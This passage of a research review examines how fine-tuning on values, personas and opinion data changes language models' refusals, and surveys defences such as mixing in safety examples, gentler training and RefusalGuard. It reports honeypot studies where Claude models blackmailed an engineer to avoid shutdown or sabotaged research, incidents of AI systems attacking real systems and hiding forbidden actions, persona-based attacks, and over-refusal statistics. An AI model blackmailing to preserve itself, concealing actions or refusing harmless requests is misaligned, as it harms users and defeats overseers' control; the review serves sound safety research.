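Arora and colleagues treat values as traits that show in a model's replies, such as honesty or humor, instead of goals that guide a person's life. They started with four public preference datasets and used a language model to list the values in each preferred and rejected answer. For each of 15 values, they kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it. If the rejected answer expressed the value, they swapped the labels so that training always rewarded it.

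The researchers used DPO and LoRA to train eight models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. Three were base models, two had received only supervised fine-tuning, and three were the developers' finished aligned models. The researchers then added a system prompt telling each model to express its value, and sent it 500 harmful requests from AdvBench. Another language model judged whether each reply made a reasonable attempt to fulfill the request.

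Averaged over the eight models, refusals rose after fine-tuning on empathy, honesty, legality or privacy. They fell after fine-tuning on violence or deception, and most of all after fine-tuning on creativity. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so the training had not just damaged the models' general abilities.

The table shows some differences among the datasets behind these results. To check the labels, the researchers had three people read each of 100 answers per value. Label accuracy is the share of those answers in which at least one reader saw the value.

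| Value | Training pairs | Pairs with swapped labels | Label accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 53% | 38% | Rose |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 55% | 84% | Rose |
| Legality | 8,543 | 48% | 94% | Rose |
| Privacy | 6,425 | 51% | 77% | Rose |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 49% | 73% | Fell most |
| Deception | 1,780 | 62% | 97% | Fell |
| Violence | 637 | 64% | 99% | Fell |

### Other explanations for the change in refusals

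Some of this training probably amounted to refusal training. Two of the four source datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, include human judgments about which answer is less harmful. If a user asks for help breaking into an account, an answer that refuses because this is illegal would get the label "legality", while one that gives clever instructions might get the label "creativity". Arora and colleagues point out that the data for positive values did not come only from safety datasets. But even a modest number of pairs like this could matter, since a few safety examples were enough to restore refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

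Swapping the labels adds to this problem. People who compared a harmful answer with a harmless one usually rejected the harmful one, and a swap reverses their judgment. Almost two-thirds of the violence pairs had swapped labels, so training on them may have directly rewarded answers that people had rejected as unsafe. A model could then refuse less because it had learned to prefer harmful answers, whether or not it had acquired violence as a general trait. After the training, the aligned models hardly expressed violence or deception in ordinary writing.

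The amount of data also varied greatly. Creativity had about 48 times as many training pairs as violence, and the researchers used five passes over each dataset. The extra training could explain why creativity reduced refusals more than violence did, even if creativity is not the more dangerous value. The empathy result is also hard to interpret because readers saw empathy in only 38% of the sampled answers. The researchers suggest that people overlook empathy because they expect it from every chatbot. Still, with such an uncertain label, the dataset's 66,509 pairs may be closer to general preference data than to examples of empathy.

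The system prompt may have mattered more than the training, at least in the aligned models. Arora and colleagues measured how often a model expressed its target value when it wrote about political issues:

| Model | Original | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 aligned | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2 aligned | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
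| Mistral aligned | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the aligned models, training alone added less than 2 percentage points, while the prompt alone added between 13 and 51. The refusal results come from models that had both the training and the prompt, so much of the change in these models could disappear without the prompt. The prompt would also favor refusal for some values and not for others. A model can express honesty, legality or privacy while declining a request, but it is hard to express creativity that way.

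The average over the eight models also combines base models with aligned ones. The base models had received no refusal training, so they had few refusals to lose, and a rise in their refusals means that they learned something new. A fall in an aligned model's refusals means that its existing training to refuse became weaker. The researchers conclude that value training affects even instruction-trained models, but the average doesn't show how much of the effect came from those models.

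The tests also don't measure over-refusal. A model trained to mention the law or protect privacy might decline a harmless question about how the police trace a phone, and the AdvBench score would not reflect it.

These points resolve most of the conflict between the two studies. Choi and colleagues trained a base model on arguments with no demonstrations of refusal and found more toxic sentences. Arora and colleagues trained mostly on answers from chat assistants, some of which probably were refusals, and then asked for the value again in the prompt. To attribute a change in refusals to values, a test would need to use only aligned models, remove the safety pairs and leave out the system prompt. It would also need a control copy of the model, trained on the same number of pairs with randomly swapped labels, to show how much refusals drop when the training data express no consistent value.

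### Personas, warmth and culture

A persona is a character that a user or developer asks a model to adopt. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, paired more than 11,000 statements about contested issues with personas based on Schwartz's values. GPT-4.1 rewrote the statements and personas over several rounds to provoke a harmful answer from GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded for 47% of topics from a debate website and 55% of topics from the news.

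The researchers judged harm by UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, which include human rights and respect for diversity. Under this standard, a religious persona may argue against same-sex marriage but may not demean gay people. Human annotators agreed with the automated judge on 89% of 60 sampled answers.

These personas made open models much more harmful without any change to their weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers rose from 0.051 without a persona to 0.574 with one. Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on answers rewritten to follow the UNESCO principles while keeping to the persona's values. Harmfulness with a persona fell to 0.251, while the score for faithfulness to the persona fell only from 0.789 to 0.671. Harmfulness also fell in the other four models they trained.

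Training on value-laden personas can make a model's answers safer if the target answers are respectful. It also slightly lowered the toxicity of two Gemma models on the sentence-completion test that Choi and colleagues used, whereas value tuning had raised Llama-2's toxicity on the same test. This supports the idea that the content and form of the target answers matter more than whether the data expresses values.

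The two studies also disagree about which values are risky. In Shen and colleagues' tests, personas based on power and tradition provoked harmful answers most reliably, and those based on universalism and self-direction did so less often, whereas in the earlier study universalism and self-direction had some of the strongest links to harm. The studies used very different requests, so a value may be risky for one kind of request and protective for another.

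Shen and colleagues' experiment measures harmful opinions, not refusals of hazardous requests. None of the topics involves a request for help with a crime, and the researchers count a model's refusal to take the persona's side as a failure.

According to Arora and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned several models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and made more mistakes on factual and medical questions. In Arora and colleagues' own tests, training on any of the 15 values made models validate users' feelings and opinions more often.

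The empathy-trained models in the AdvBench test refused harmful requests more often than the originals, so friendliness and compliance do not necessarily rise together. A more sycophantic model might still give in more easily to a harmful request, but sycophancy scores can't replace testing the same harmful requests on a model before and after warmth training.

Cultural tuning, which adapts a model to the values of a country or community, needs the same kind of test. The 140 survey profiles in Choi and colleagues' study are a partial substitute, because they describe the values of real Europeans. However, the researchers picked the respondents who most resembled the extreme profiles, and the published toxicity average combines the real and artificial profiles. That average is therefore weak evidence of how a country's typical values would affect a model, and it doesn't measure refusals.

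### When value training makes behavior safer

The strongest evidence that value training can improve safety comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It tested Claude models in honeypots, fictional situations that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

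Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar honeypots reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with added instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its ethics. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the new one it more often explained why, and training on that set reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

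Training on about 3 million tokens of ethical advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of honeypot examples, although the advice looked nothing like the test. In the advice data, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for help, and the assistant answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated test for misaligned behavior.

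The result depended on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%, almost as high as before the training. Two datasets that cover the same dilemmas and express broadly similar values can therefore have very different effects.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Training on both lowered the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and some were about ordinary but difficult conversations.

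The training behind these results differs from most value fine-tuning in ways that probably matter. Anthropic chose the values for safety, and many of the advice questions give the assistant a chance to help someone break rules or escape oversight. A thoughtful answer to such a question is close to a refusal with reasons. A company that trains a model to be playful or ambitious would have no such examples unless it added them.

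Honeypots also test whether a model misbehaves when it has an opportunity, which is different from refusing hazardous requests. But the two seem related. When Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on harmful user requests, its behavior in honeypots improved faster if the requests came with varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools.

The same researchers also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a honeypot when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They think the story made the model act less like the Claude character that safety training had shaped and more like the AI characters in its pretraining text. If refusals depend partly on a model's character, fine-tuning it to adopt a new character might weaken them, even if that character is kind. The experiment changed only the name in the prompt, so this effect of fine-tuning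 remains a prediction.

Anthropic's later assessment is more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

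Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Good behavior on a test that resembles the training data is therefore weak evidence about behavior elsewhere, and a developer who trains a model on values should test it on requests that the value data does not cover.

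### How long trained values last

Values that a developer adds at one stage of training can fade at the next, much as refusals do. Seawell and colleagues trained a Llama model to be compassionate, and it lost much of that compassion after further training on Dolly. The Dolly examples were all in English, but the model's compassion score on questions in other languages also fell, from 38.6% to 22.9%. Testing a value in only one language could therefore miss part of the loss.

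Training on programming examples had preserved compassion when the model learned by imitation, but not when it learned by reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts, the score on the English questions fell from about 60% to 30.3% with programming data and to 15.4% with general helpfulness data, though neither run was meant to reduce compassion. The two runs used different reward models to score the answers, so the gap between them may not come from the subject of the data.

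Some of the apparent loss may be a general decline in quality, since a model that answers badly will also express compassion badly. On control questions, the original model scored 56%, the Dolly-trained copy 22% and the programming-trained copy 78%. The wider claim about moral reasoning looks even weaker. The programming-trained copy's lead on English questions shrank from 25.5 points to 2.8 when the same questions were run again, so the result was unstable even before the researchers included other languages.

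Kutasov and colleagues found that values could last longer. They trained versions of a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then applied reinforcement learning to these and to an ordinary version. The versions trained on the documents started out better behaved and kept their advantage throughout. But the reinforcement learning was meant to make the models harmless, so it rewarded the kind of behavior the documents described. Compassion for animals, by contrast, faded in training on Dolly, which has no examples that reward it.

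The two results are consistent if a value lasts when later training supports it and fades when later training ignores it. If a developer trains a model on honesty and respect for the law, and it refuses more harmful requests as a result, a customer who then fine-tunes it on ordinary instructions could erode both the values and the refusals that depended on them. Seawell and colleagues measured only the values, so a natural next step would be to send their models harmful requests before and after the Dolly training and see whether refusals fade at the same rate.

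## Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data

The simplest way to protect a model's refusals is to add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal or another safe answer. About a hundred well-chosen safety examples can prevent most of the damage from several thousand task examples. Poorly chosen ones can make the damage worse, and too many safety examples make a model decline harmless requests. Ready-made safety datasets can also teach a model to avoid questions on which its developers want it to express opinions.

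### How the method works

The developer first chooses harmful requests, preferably covering every kind of harm the model should refuse, and pairs each with a refusal written by a person or generated by a language model. The developer then decides how many of these examples to include, puts them in the same prompt format as the task data, shuffles the two sets together and trains as usual. After training, the developer tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether it also refuses harmless ones, and how well it performs the task.

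With $m$ task examples and $n$ safety examples, the combined loss that Chen, Shen and colleagues studied becomes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(r_j \mid h_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the target answer to task prompt $x_i$, $r_j$ is the refusal of harmful request $h_j$, and $\lambda$ is again the weight on the safety data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the loss as a single average over both datasets, which fixes $\lambda$ at $s/(1-s)$, where $s = n/(m+n)$ is the safety data's share of all examples. A share of 5% gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.053. Many training programs average over tokens instead of examples, and then a short refusal counts for less than a long answer.

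A safety example adds almost nothing to the loss while the model is nearly certain to refuse the request. If task training makes the refusal less likely, the loss rises and training on the example pushes the model back towards refusing.

The correction works only in batches that contain a safety example. With a 5% share and randomly drawn batches of 16, the chance that a batch contains at least one is

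$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

So about 44% of updates do nothing to protect refusals. If safety examples make up 1% of the data, only about 15% of batches contain one. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that most of the loss of refusal can happen in the first ten updates, so it would be sensible to put a safety example in every batch.

Generic helpful data, such as ordinary questions about cooking or programming, can dilute the effect of a narrow dataset, as when Graham and colleagues mixed it with partisan answers. Unlike safety examples, though, it doesn't show the model what to refuse. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of this kind, often weakened refusals.

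### The first experiments

Qi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. They mixed safety examples into each of their three kinds of fine-tuning data and measured the harmfulness rate on their 330 requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0 | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | 250 | 21.8% |
| Alpaca | 500 | 19.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 22.1% |
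| 100 openly harmful examples | 0 | 91.8% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 10 | 72.1% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 100 | 23.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0 | 87.3% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 3 | 43.3% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 5 | 40.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 10 | 13.0% |

Safety data helped in every case but never brought refusals back to the original model's level. The rate of harmful responses was 5.5% before training on Alpaca, and even the best mixture left it more than three times as high. Increasing the number of safety examples from 250 to 1,000 made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that imitating refusals can't fully replace the reinforcement learning behind the original alignment. However, 1,000 examples were only about 2% of the data, so a larger share might have worked better.

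Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made the safety examples for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* from 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the questions into instructions and write safe responses, most of them refusals, then reviewed the responses by hand. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca and trained two LLaMA models and a Falcon model on the combined data.

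Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The models did about as well as before on standard benchmarks. But with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless questions from XSTest. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* credits Bianchi and colleagues with the rule of thumb that about 5% safety data is often enough, which is close to 1,000 examples in 21,000.

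That rule may not apply to aligned models, because Bianchi and colleagues started with base models. Their experiment shows how many examples it takes to teach a model to refuse, while a developer who fine-tunes a chat model wants to preserve the refusals the model already has.

They also found that the form of the requests matters. Models trained to refuse questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to comply when instructed to write a guide to doing so. Training on instructions, or on an equal mix of questions and instructions, worked better.

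Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, used a language model to reword safety examples in the format and style of the task data. If the task is multiple choice, for instance, the harmful request becomes a multiple-choice question too. They tested this mainly on Llama-2-7b-Chat, with task data rewritten to make the model more obedient. In most cases, the reworded safety data kept the harmfulness rate below 5%, even at only 1% of the mixture. In one case, ordinary safety data left the rate above 40% even at half of the mixture.

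Models trained on the reworded examples typically refused more harmless XSTest questions than models trained on other mixtures. All of them still refused fewer than the original model, which refused 78%.

Eiras and colleagues also trained the model on the original task data, and its harmfulness did not rise. They concluded that well-meaning developers are unlikely to produce a harmful model this way. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *DataRx*. In their experiments with three newer models, fine-tuning weakened refusals much more on most tasks when the learning rate was ten times higher. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so a well-meaning developer has a reason to choose it.

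### Which safety examples work best

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) sorted the safety dataset from 2023 into four types of examples: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. They added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. Adding refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness the most.

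Spreading the safety examples evenly over categories of harm helped further. Without safety data, about 58% of adversarial prompts from the SALAD-Bench benchmark succeeded against the Llama 2 model. With 150 safety examples, 27.4% succeeded when the examples were chosen at random and 20.4% when they were spread over the categories. With 1,000 examples, the figures were 7.1% and 6.3%, so careful selection matters most when the safety set is small. Over-refusal rose with the number of examples, which is another reason to prefer a small, varied set.

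Which safety examples work best also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues gave models harmful requests and separated those the model refused from those it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests that the model had answered unsafely protected it better than training on those it had refused. This is consistent with how the loss works, because a refusal that the model already gives adds little to the loss.

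DataRx turns this into a continuous score. It takes 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers and averages the model's internal representations of each group at every layer, giving a refusal center $C_r^l$ and a compliance center $C_c^l$ for layer $l$. For a request $x$ with answer $y$, the refusal score over $L$ layers is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^l(x,y),\, C_r^l\right) - \cos\left(h^l(x,y),\, C_c^l\right)\right]$$

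where $h^l(x,y)$ is the representation of the pair at layer $l$, and the cosine measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. DataRx selects the examples with the largest $R(x, y^{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y^{\text{own}})$, the gap between the dataset's refusal and the model's own answer.

The researchers compared several ways of choosing and preparing safety data, using one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives harmfulness rates, averaged over seven tasks and three benchmarks, with safety data from two public collections, Aegis and BeaverTails.

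| Safety data | Llama 3 8B, Aegis | Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5 7B, Aegis | Qwen2.5 7B, BeaverTails | Mistral 7B, Aegis | Mistral 7B, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Random examples | 7.5% | 59.2% | 13.8% | 50.1% | 37.8% | 88.3% |
| Reworded to match the task | 6.1% | 20.5% | 9.6% | 17.7% | 30.1% | 72.6% |
| Answers rewritten by the model itself | 12.2% | 21.5% | 20.7% | 35.4% | 39.9% | 82.2% |
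| Refusals spread over harm categories | 6.0% | 27.9% | 5.7% | 22.7% | 32.9% | 71.7% |
| DataRx selection | 4.3% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 12.3% | 30.0% | 62.4% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models more harmful than adding no safety data. The researchers blame noise in the dataset, which contains unsafe answers as well as safe ones, so a random sample may include examples of complying with harmful requests. Developers should therefore read a safety dataset, or at least filter it for genuine refusals, before using it.

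Much of DataRx's advantage over random selection probably comes from such filtering, because DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests. It is fairer to compare DataRx with the method that selects refusals spread over harm categories, since that method filters too. DataRx still did better in all six cases, by 1 to 14 points. Accuracy on the tasks usually changed by no more than about 2 points.

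The benefit depended on the task. Adding randomly chosen Aegis examples lowered Llama 3's harmfulness rate from 31.0% to 5.4% after training on grade-school mathematics, but only from 28.5% to 21.8% after training on code. Rewording the examples to match the code data hardly helped, so a difference in format doesn't seem to explain the smaller drop. Developers therefore can't assume that a safety set will work as well when they fine-tune a model on a different task.

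### Refusals in the model's own words

Training a model on refusals it wrote itself should change it less than training it on refusals from another source, because it already assigns their wording a high probability. The DataRx results only partly support this. In all three models, answers that the model had rewritten did better than the original BeaverTails answers but worse than the original Aegis answers. Rewriting may help mainly by replacing bad answers. If the original refusals are already good, the model may learn less from its own version of them.

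A dataset of generated refusals can also lack the most useful examples. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 harmful political prompts and kept only the answers that a classifier accepted as refusals. The first attempt produced no accepted refusal for 19.9% of the prompts. Discarding these prompts would have removed requests that the model tends not to refuse, which are probably the most useful ones for training. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this share to 0.2%.

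The evidence for using a model's own words is clearer for harmless examples. When the same researchers replaced imported answers to harmless prompts with the model's own, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while harmfulness rose modestly. On current evidence, a developer might import well-checked refusals and have the original model answer the harmless prompts.

### Limiting over-refusal

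If a dataset pairs every alarming request with a refusal, a model can learn to refuse anything alarming. Harmless examples prevent this best when they resemble the harmful ones. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful prompts refused 74–84% of harmless prompts that looked like attempts to bypass its safeguards. Adding an equal number of such harmless prompts to the training data lowered this to 30–51%. It also raised the success rate of real attacks from 2–3% to 5–8%.

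*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared 248 harmless examples, written to match the cues that set off refusals, with about 22,000 generic examples from Alpaca. The small matched set gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) found its best balance with equal numbers of examples for each goal, 1,200 for safety and 1,200 to reduce over-refusal.

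General data still helps keep refusals from dominating the training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian model whose developers increased the number of refusals without adding more general data. The general data's share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. In a follow-up experiment with only 16 harmful test requests, the model refused all of them until general data reached 40% of the mixture, when it refused one fewer (93.8%).

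The wording of the refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* trained base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples. When the safety answers began with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions. When the safety answers gave only the reasons, it answered 71%. It complied with 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests in both cases, but dropping the stock refusal raised compliance on a second benchmark of harmful requests from 2% to 6%. Reasons that named the requested action worked better than general ones.

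In a further experiment, the researchers added a stock refusal only to answers to requests containing the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%. A model can therefore learn to associate stock refusals with particular words. It is less clear that developers should remove stock refusals when fine-tuning an aligned model, because its existing refusals depend heavily on those opening phrases.

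### A dataset of 200 opinions

For a dataset of 200 opinion examples, like the ones Graham and colleagues used for economics, a 5% share means only 10 or 11 safety examples, enough for at most one in each of Qi's 11 categories of harm. With 16 examples per update, each pass through the data takes about 13 updates, and about 6 of them would include no safety examples.

The number of different safety examples probably matters as well as their share, because ten examples cover little of what the model should refuse. Ten may sometimes be enough for a model that has only recently lost its refusals, as Guo and colleagues found after training on 100 Alpaca examples. But when Qi and colleagues trained on 100 openly harmful examples, 50 safety examples worked far better than 10. Opinion data should do less damage than openly harmful examples do, so these results suggest a range to try rather than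 a fixed requirement.

A reasonable first attempt would be to add 50 refusals spread over categories of harm, and 50 harmless requests that resemble the refused ones. The refusals would make up about 17% of the data, and about 95% of batches would contain at least one. The developer should also check that the model still expresses the intended opinions, since a third of its training examples would be about something else.

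### When the refusals contradict the intended values

Safety datasets often contain more than refusals of dangerous requests. In the 2023 dataset, the target answer to a request for the worst insults begins by describing what an AI language model's programming allows. Pham and colleagues found a harmless instruction to research Kentucky's laws on store robbery paired with a warning that robbery is wrong. Guan and colleagues reproduced an example from another dataset in which the target answer says that the model cannot form opinions.

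If a developer trains a model to defend a position on abortion and adds a safety dataset in which the model declines to discuss abortion, the two parts of the loss push the model toward opposite behaviors on nearly the same question. Chen, Shen and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which a larger $\lambda$ better protects hazard refusals but also brings back more of the opinion avoidance that the developer wanted to remove.

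The conflict may arise even if no question appears in both datasets, because refusals can spread to neighbouring subjects. In the closest experiment, López-Ávila and colleagues tried to add political refusals rather than remove them. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda, manipulation and targeted political persuasion while still answering other political questions. In their strongest run, refusals of the harmful political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. But refusals of XSTest's harmless questions, most of which have nothing to do with politics, also rose from 2% to 74%.

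On general safety benchmarks, the same training lowered the share of unsafe answers from 26.3% to 0.1%. Training this model on political refusals also strengthened its hazard refusals, so the two were not cleanly separate. This is a reason to worry that training away political refusals would weaken hazard refusals, though the experiment didn't test that. Much of the apparent gain in safety may also come from the model refusing almost anything that looked sensitive.

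Paired examples made the model much better at distinguishing harmful political requests from harmless ones. For each harmful request, the researchers generated a harmless one on the same topic, then added about 5,000 of the harmless ones to the training data. On new pairs, the model refused 4.2% of the harmless requests, down from 32.9%, and 87.7% of the harmful ones, down from 91.9%.

However, the harmless requests in this experiment called for factual or neutral answers, and Qwen3-8B had not been trained to express opinions. No published study appears to have added refusal examples to the data used to train a model to express opinions, then measured both how often the model refuses hazardous requests and how often it avoids giving opinions.

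Until someone runs that test, a developer can reduce the conflict by editing the refusal set. *Refuse without Refusal*, for example, removed prompts unrelated to safety from the 2023 dataset before sampling from it. For an opinion-tuned model, the developer should also remove questions that only ask for a view, and cut stock phrases such as "I don't have opinions" from the remaining answers. Each refusal should give the harm as its reason, not the political subject.

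The safety examples should still include requests for dangerous political material. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model could reject a bigoted claim when asked for its opinion, yet write an argument for the same claim when instructed to. Examples of refusing such instructions are useful even when the model is free to give its opinions. The developer could pair each dangerous request with a harmless one on the same subject and answer the harmless one with the intended opinion. For example, they could pair a request for a threat to keep someone from voting with a request for an argument for changing the voting age.

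## Limiting the change to the weights and restoring refusals afterwards

Developers can also protect refusals without adding safety examples to the task data, by training more gently, blocking changes that affect refusal, or undoing part of the change afterwards. In one study, better training settings alone cut the share of harmful requests that a model answered from 16% to under 5%. There is less independent evidence, and in the one retest described here the results varied with the model and the task. Most of these methods also pull a model back towards its original behavior, which may be a problem when the developer wants to change its opinions.

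*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Only a model's original developer can easily apply a defense before fine-tuning, for example by making the refusal training deeper. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can apply one during or after fine-tuning, or add a safety prompt when people use the model.

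### Gentler training

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss of refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca with different learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of epochs and amounts of gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients from several batches before each weight update. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation all preserved refusals better.

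The table compares ordinary training with the best settings found, added safety data, and weight averaging. The harmfulness rate is the share of harmful requests whose replies contained no typical refusal phrase. MT-Bench scores general conversation from 1 to 10.

| Training data | Method | Harmfulness rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary settings | 16.0% | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Best settings | 4.6% | 4.89 |
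| Dolly | Added safety data | 4.8% | 4.30 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Ordinary settings | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best settings | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Added safety data | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.1% | 5.38 |

Better settings therefore protected refusals about as well as safety data did. Longer training at a learning rate of 0.00002 also lowered the rate from 15.6% to 8.6%, but at 0.00005 the rate stayed high. This difference may help explain why studies disagree about the effect of extra epochs.

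Finding good settings takes many trial runs, so Kim and colleagues propose averaging the weights during training instead. After each update $t$, they compute

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ are the current weights, $\bar\theta_t$ is the running average and $\eta$ is the share that the previous average keeps. The best value of $\eta$ in their comparison was 0.25. At 0.4 the harmfulness rate fell to zero, but the MT-Bench score also fell, to 3.29.

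The formula doesn't fully explain these results. If the average starts at the original weights, their share after $t$ updates is $\eta^t$, which for $\eta = 0.25$ is about one in a million after ten updates. The final average would then be almost the same as the final weights from ordinary training. The paper also describes using the original model's weights in the updates, and mixing those weights back in at every step would keep the model much closer to the original. A developer copying the method should check the code as well as the formula.

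Averaging also lowered the harmfulness rate of two other models trained on Dolly, from 63.5% to 3.1% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 49.0% to 1.5% for Phi-3. It helped less on WildJailbreak, a set of requests written to get around refusals, where Qwen's rate fell only from 83.1% to 70.6%. The paper gives no WildJailbreak scores for the original models, so some of that weakness may have been there before fine-tuning.

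MT-Bench also doesn't test any skill that the original model lacked. Teaching a new task may require larger changes to the weights, since a higher learning rate generally improved accuracy in the DataRx experiments.

LoRA is another way to limit the change. Guo and colleagues found that it prevented the sudden loss of refusals in Llama 3.1 8B after 100 Alpaca examples, but not the gradual loss over 5,000. It worked better in Qwen2.5 7B, where the harmfulness rate after 5,000 examples was 9.1% with LoRA and 57.9% with full fine-tuning.

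They also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), which searches for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. After 100 examples, ASAM roughly halved Qwen's rate, to 32.7%, but lowered Llama's only to 63.3%. After 5,000 examples, it gave neither model much protection. The full fine-tuning runs used a learning rate of 0.00005, at which Kim and colleagues also saw lasting damage, so gentler settings might have narrowed LoRA's advantage.

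### Protecting refusal directions during training

A more targeted approach is to let the model change freely except in the ways that matter most for refusal. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, first find a few directions in the aligned model's internal representations that are associated with refusing. They then freeze the model's weights and train small modules that edit the representations as text passes through the layers. The training objective penalizes any part of an edit that lies along the refusal directions:

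$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_\ell(x)|}\sum_{p\in \mathcal{P}_\ell(x)}\left\|B_\ell B_\ell^{\top}\left(\tilde h_{\ell,p}-h_{\ell,p}\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the task data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For training text $x$, $h_{\ell,p}$ is the representation at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, and $\tilde h_{\ell,p}$ is the same representation after the edit. $\mathcal{P}_\ell(x)$ is the set of positions that the module edits. The columns of $B_\ell$ are the refusal directions, so multiplying the edit by $B_\ell B_\ell^{\top}$ keeps only the part along them. If an edit moves a representation 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units at right angles to all of them, the penalty is $9\lambda$, because only the 3 units count.

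Asif and Amiri tested the method by training two models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The first three results columns show the share of harmful requests that succeeded on each of three benchmarks, and the fourth shows the share of AdvBench replies that a judge rated at or near maximum harmfulness.

| Model | Method | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench | Rated most harmful (AdvBench) | GSM8K accuracy |
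|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | LoRA | 42.0% | 39.0% | 46.0% | 48% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | RefusalGuard | 5.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 28% | 74.3% |
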